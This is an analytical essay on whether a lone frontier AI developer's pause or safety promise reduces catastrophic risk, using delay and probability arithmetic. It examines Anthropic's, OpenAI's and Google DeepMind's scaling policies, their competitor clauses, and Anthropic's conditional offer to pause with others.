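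If the rival carries on as before, the delay is the smaller of *P* and *G*. A pause shorter than the lead delays the frontier by its full length, and the leader still reaches it first. In the example, the first four months of the pause produce the whole delay, and the other eight only let the rival finish eight months ahead. The closest American rivals were a few weeks apart in 2026, so even a long pause by one of them would probably have delayed the frontier by only weeks unless others slowed too.

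The rival's reaction is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The formula also assumes that the rival keeps its new speed until it reaches the capability. That is reasonable for a nearby capability, but it exaggerates the effect of a short pause on a distant one.

### How much risk one developer can remove

A developer might also pause to make its own models safer, whatever happens to the date. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

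1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the total becomes

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.995 ≈ 8.2%

So a developer that makes itself four times as safe removes about a seventh of the total risk. Closing down entirely would only lower the total to 7.8%, but the total would fall to 2.5% if all five developers became four times as safe.

Rivals can easily undo the improvement or add to it. If the careful developer's customers leave for rivals that rush to serve them, raising each rival's risk from 2% to 2.4%, the total goes back up to 9.7%. If the developer instead publishes a safety method that lowers each rival's risk to 1.6%, the total falls to 6.7%. This reduction is slightly larger than the one from the developer's own improvement, even though each of the four rivals cuts its risk by only a fifth, much less than the developer did.

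The example treats all five developers as equally dangerous. If one careless developer instead has a risk of 6% and four careful ones have 1% each, the total is 9.7%. Cutting one careful developer's risk to 0.5% lowers the total to 9.2%, while cutting the careless developer's risk to 0.5% lowers it to 4.4%. Safety promises would reduce the total most if they came from careless developers, but those developers are the least likely to make them.

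The risks may not be independent either. If all five developers rely on the same flawed technique and would fail together, the total risk is only 2%, but one developer's extra care removes none of it. In that case, finding the flaw and telling everyone would help far more.

### Which promises are worth making

A developer can make roughly six kinds of safety promise. Their value depends on whether AI's course follows mainly from the developer's own choices, from its interactions with rivals and governments, or from outside trends such as the supply of chips.

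| Promise | If own choices dominate | If interactions dominate | If outside trends dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Valuable, up to the length of the lead | Short pauses alone, and longer ones if rivals join | Hardly changes the date |
| Withholding a release | Keeps a capability scarce for a long time | Also slows rivals that learn from the model | Gives defenders a few weeks or months |
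| Securing models | Essential, because theft could end the lead | Valuable for the same reason, though leads are short | Worth less once others have an equivalent |
| Safety research | Valuable | Valuable if rivals can afford to use it | Among the most valuable |
| Publishing methods | Safety methods only | Cheap safety methods above all | Safety methods, as widely as possible |
| Seeking regulation | Insurance against losing the lead | The most valuable | Valuable if the rules cover chips and users everywhere |

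If a developer's own choices mostly determine AI's trajectory, it probably has methods that others would take a long time to find. With an 18-month lead, it could pause for a year, delay the frontier by the whole year, and still be six months ahead. But if someone steals its model at the start of the pause and the gap shrinks to one month, the delay falls from 12 months to one. Such a developer should therefore promise security and a pause together, and shouldn't publish the methods that give it the lead.

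OpenAI may have been in roughly this position when few others believed in scaling. Developers' leads are short in 2026, so this position doesn't describe the pace of AI today well, though it still describes how each developer's own models behave.

If interactions dominate, a developer should mostly make promises that change what others do. A conditional commitment to a long pause lets it offer restraint without giving the lead to a rival that refuses. Regulation looks even better. In Gan's model of three labs, restraint by one lab achieved 27% of the improvement from a common rule, so in that model, raising the chance of a common rule by 27 percentage points is worth as much as one lab's certain restraint. A developer can also restrain itself while advocating a common rule, and legislators may take its advice more seriously if it does.

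If outside trends dominate, several companies will reach each capability as soon as computing power allows, and one company's pause hardly matters. A short delay in release can still help if people use the time well. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and the people repairing them couldn't keep up. The value of another month's delay would have depended on how many more flaws they could fix.

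Safety research stays valuable in such a world because whoever builds the next system can use the results. Regulation has to cover every company that can buy enough chips, which is hard for one government to achieve and harder for one developer.

A developer that doesn't know which of the three descriptions is right can still make some promises with little regret. It can promise to do safety research, publish the parts that don't speed up capabilities, protect its models from theft, support binding rules, and pause for about as long as its lead. Promising an unconditional pause of a year or more is much riskier, because such a pause helps mainly if the developer is far ahead or if others follow.

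Promises also change the company that makes them. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic built better filters for dangerous questions and answers, and put the full set of protections into use in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits its written policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching models. This effect doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it is one of the better arguments for making promises alone.

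### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, it would pause.

Anthropic's commitments always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. As Williams and Freund point out, the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional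 in principle, but many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a high standard that the company could lower if rivals didn't match it. The policy it adopted that day starts with a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. These include a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, that is meant to stop governments from stealing a model.

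Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

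Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause. A policy with milder consequences may produce more honest risk assessments, but it also gives the company less reason to act on them.

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy four times since February. The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors.

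| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
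| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard greatly reduces an important risk, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

If a rival ignores a pause, the leader can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Anthropic promises that if it is in the lead, it will wait until that lead is gone. That covers nearly all the delay it could cause directly, without the further waiting that would only put it behind.

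The promise's conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic would need "clear evidence" that no competitor was close, but rivals in 2026 were often weeks apart and used their best models internally before releasing them. Where the promise depends on competitors having strong safety measures, one careless company is enough to cancel it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had.

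The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also very high. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress would have to undergo a "dramatic acceleration" that was probably due to automated research. The acceleration test requires two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If better methods and more chips together usually make training nine times as effective each year, they would have to make it about 81 times as effective in a year.

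In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under the July version, Anthropic wouldn't count a case in which automated research kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. In that case, the industry could depend heavily on automated research without triggering either promise to delay.

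Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This allows its leaders to be cautious but doesn't require them to be. The main difference from the old policy is that doubt about competitors now counts in favour of carrying on, under the new appendix, whereas doubt about a model's safety used to count in favour of stronger safeguards.

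If Anthropic goes ahead on the grounds that other companies are just as dangerous, it must explain the decision in its regular risk reports. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its independent trust must both approve the report.

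These checks are useful because the argument is easy to abuse. In the five-developer example, each company can correctly say that the total risk would still be 7.8% without it, so it adds less than 2 percentage points. Together, though, the five companies produce a risk of 9.6%.

### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels of danger. The company doesn't release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary, but senior leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

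In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

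The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one careless developer releases a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while four others release models with a 0.5% risk each. The total risk is 11.8%. If one of the four relaxes its safeguards and its risk rises to 2%, the total becomes 13.1%, a small increase compared with the risk the careless developer has already created. If all four follow the same reasoning and do this, the total reaches 17%. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because 2% is still much safer than 10%.

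OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released something, while Anthropic's old exception could apply when a rival was about to cross a threshold. The public acknowledgment would at least let outsiders object, but neither company's text gives them a way to stop the change.

The *Preparedness Framework* also leaves a lot to judgment even if no rival does anything. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The policy still had some force, since OpenAI restricted the work on Astra in August 2026 when it couldn't rule out that level.

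In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it complies with California's and Europe's laws, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for dealing with the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting that framework in August. By late September, OpenAI wrote that it was also working on a framework for the safety documents it wants developers to produce before they continue frontier training. The new version of the *Preparedness Framework* could keep the clause about competitors, tighten it or drop it, and that choice will matter more than most of the technical detail.

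Google DeepMind published a framework in 2024 that Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its original Responsible Scaling Policy. METR compared company policies and found that DeepMind's includes conditions for halting both release and development. The important question for any such policy is whether those conditions still apply when a competitor ignores them.

### Anthropic's offer to pause with others

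Anthropic set out its current position on pausing in *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company in June 2026. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They don't think this has happened yet or is inevitable, but they think it could happen before most institutions are ready.

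Much of their evidence is about work inside Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. A model from May 2025 achieved a threefold speedup, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

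Choosing what to work on is still harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and asked a model what it would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the work turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But in a different set of moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

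If this trend continues, a pause will become more useful, because safety research would have less time to catch up, and harder to agree on, because each developer would have more to gain from training in secret while the others waited. Anthropic's answer is a conditional commitment. It wants the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and it expects that it would slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify.

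That offer depends on a verification system that doesn't exist. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and prove it to one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the computers involved have many other uses. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic promises research on these problems but admits that similar arrangements for other technologies took decades to build.

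Some critics doubt that research would help. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the obstacle is getting rival states to commit to such a system, even if they know how to verify it. Nobody could force a powerful country to comply, and checking compliance would require surveillance of computing worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

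These objections are strongest against a worldwide, permanent halt. Three or four American companies could agree on a short pause with much simpler arrangements, although antitrust law is a problem for them. But if the critics are right about the general difficulty, Anthropic's conditional offer commits it to little, because it will probably never have to honour the offer. A developer could make its offer more serious by naming the rivals, the length of the pause and the evidence it would accept.

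### Would one pause lead to others?

Anthropic thinks a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider public discussion that Anthropic wants. The delay arithmetic supports the claim about leadership: in the example of a 12-month pause and a rival four months behind, the rival ends up eight months ahead. The pause still has some value, because the capability arrives four months later than it would have otherwise.

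Critics reply that Anthropic leaves out how others might respond to a pause. If Anthropic stopped capability work for three months, put everyone on safety and let outsiders check, OpenAI and Google would be under pressure to do the same, and governments would have to take the danger seriously. These critics cite Mythos Preview, which got governments' attention partly because it was good at hacking, but also because Anthropic had chosen not to sell it to the public. Three months is also too short for most followers to catch up.

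It helps to put a probability on this. Suppose that the pause has a chance *q* of persuading the nearest rival to stop for the same 12 months, and that otherwise the rival carries on as before. The expected delay is

4 × (1 − q) + 12 × q = 4 + 8q months

A 10% chance of persuading others to pause adds less than a month to the delay, and a 50% chance doubles it from four months to eight. The argument for pausing alone is therefore strong only if that chance is substantial. Nobody has good evidence about how large it is, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show how rivals would react.

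A lone pause could also backfire. If the evidence of danger is ambiguous, other developers and politicians may decide that the company is raising a false alarm, and a later warning would have less effect. Companies slightly behind the frontier may treat the pause as a chance to win customers and investors. And if the company loses its lead, it would be in a weaker position to propose that everyone stop racing, because it would look as though it merely wanted the others to wait.

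This gives a developer a reason to choose carefully when to pause. A pause that follows a serious accident, or rests on evidence outsiders can check, is more likely to persuade people than one based on private judgment. But a company can always decide that the right time hasn't come. It could make that harder by publishing in advance what kind of evidence would lead it to stop.

### What if the three leaders stopped?

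Some critics give a larger estimate because they believe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do most of the important work and everyone else largely follows, as in the rush to build reasoning models after o1. They argue that if those three stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later, so getting even one of them to stop would be a significant step.

We can test this with the delay formula. Suppose a follower gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. With no other developers to learn from, it would keep 86% of its speed if 12 of those points come from its own work, but only 29% if 4 do. Meta was about four months behind in mid-2026, and one forecast put Chinese developers 11 months from the level of Mythos Preview. The table shows how much later a capability that was six months away would arrive if the three leaders stopped for good.

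| Nearest remaining follower | It keeps 86% of its speed | It keeps 29% of its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months behind | 6 months later | 29 months later |
| 11 months behind | 14 months later | 54 months later |

A delay of a few years is possible only if the remaining companies depend heavily on the leaders. A follower 11 months behind would have to lose about three-quarters of its speed for the delay to reach five years, and about 87% for it to reach ten. The real delays would probably be shorter than the table's, because followers could keep learning from the leaders' existing models for some time, and could also hire the leaders' researchers and take over their chips. The loss of the leaders' research would matter more for a capability much further away, so the critics' estimate is more plausible for very advanced AI than for the next generation of models.

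The claim about one company stopping is weaker. If Anthropic stops while OpenAI and Google carry on, it delays the field only briefly. Most of the benefit comes when the last of the three stops, so a developer that stops alone is betting that the other two will stop too.

### Is futility too convenient?

The belief that a lone pause is futile suits a company that profits from continuing. Such a company can appear cautious without giving anything up by calling for a pause with others while declining to pause alone. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June essay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the share sale days earlier.

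The motive is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The arithmetic supports Anthropic's argument about a year-long pause when it has a close rival. It gives much less support to the idea that competition excuses a company from every burdensome precaution. A pause of several weeks can delay the frontier by its full length if the company's lead is at least that long, and many useful promises hardly affect the race at all. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

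Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence of sincerity. In November it put off its next large training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, although it had written little in favor of pausing alone in its June essay. The two are consistent if the company thinks it can absorb a short delay but not a long one. OpenAI seems to hold a similar view. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own pause set it back competitively. Its proposal for shared limits doesn't specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the safety check.

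The most serious answer to the critics concerns what a careful company would lose by stopping. Anthropic's policy warns that if responsible developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the responsible ones will lose their ability to do safety research. They would also have less money, and probably less influence with governments and the rest of the industry.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows why access to strong models matters for safety research. It tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, then how much of that gap the strong model could close with only the weak model supervising it. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined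 work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

But a company that pauses keeps its existing models. It could use them all for safety work, and over a few months it would lose very little by not having a newer one. It would lose more in a longer pause. The method from the supervision experiment didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, so some safety problems probably have to be studied on the models where they occur. After a year or two, a paused developer might be working on the safety of systems that nobody uses.

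Critics also question whether it matters much who leads. They argue that if capable AI can solve the problem of controlling AI, any leader will use it for that, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If the problem is too hard, Anthropic will fail too. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a careful developer would succeed and a hurried one wouldn't. Those cases are the whole reason to prefer one developer to another. They give a company that believes it is the careful one a strong argument for staying in the race, but every other developer can believe the same about itself.

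Another argument against continuing doesn't depend on rivals. A company that believes its next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe might think it wrong to impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it, even if four others are doing the same. On this view, the company should stop however little that would delay AI development. Anthropic would have to answer that its participation makes people safer overall, which means showing that its research and influence reduce the risk from others by more than its own models add. In the five-developer example, where each company's risk is 2%, the fifth company adds about 1.8 percentage points to the total. To break even, it would have to bring each of the others down from 2% to about 1.5%.
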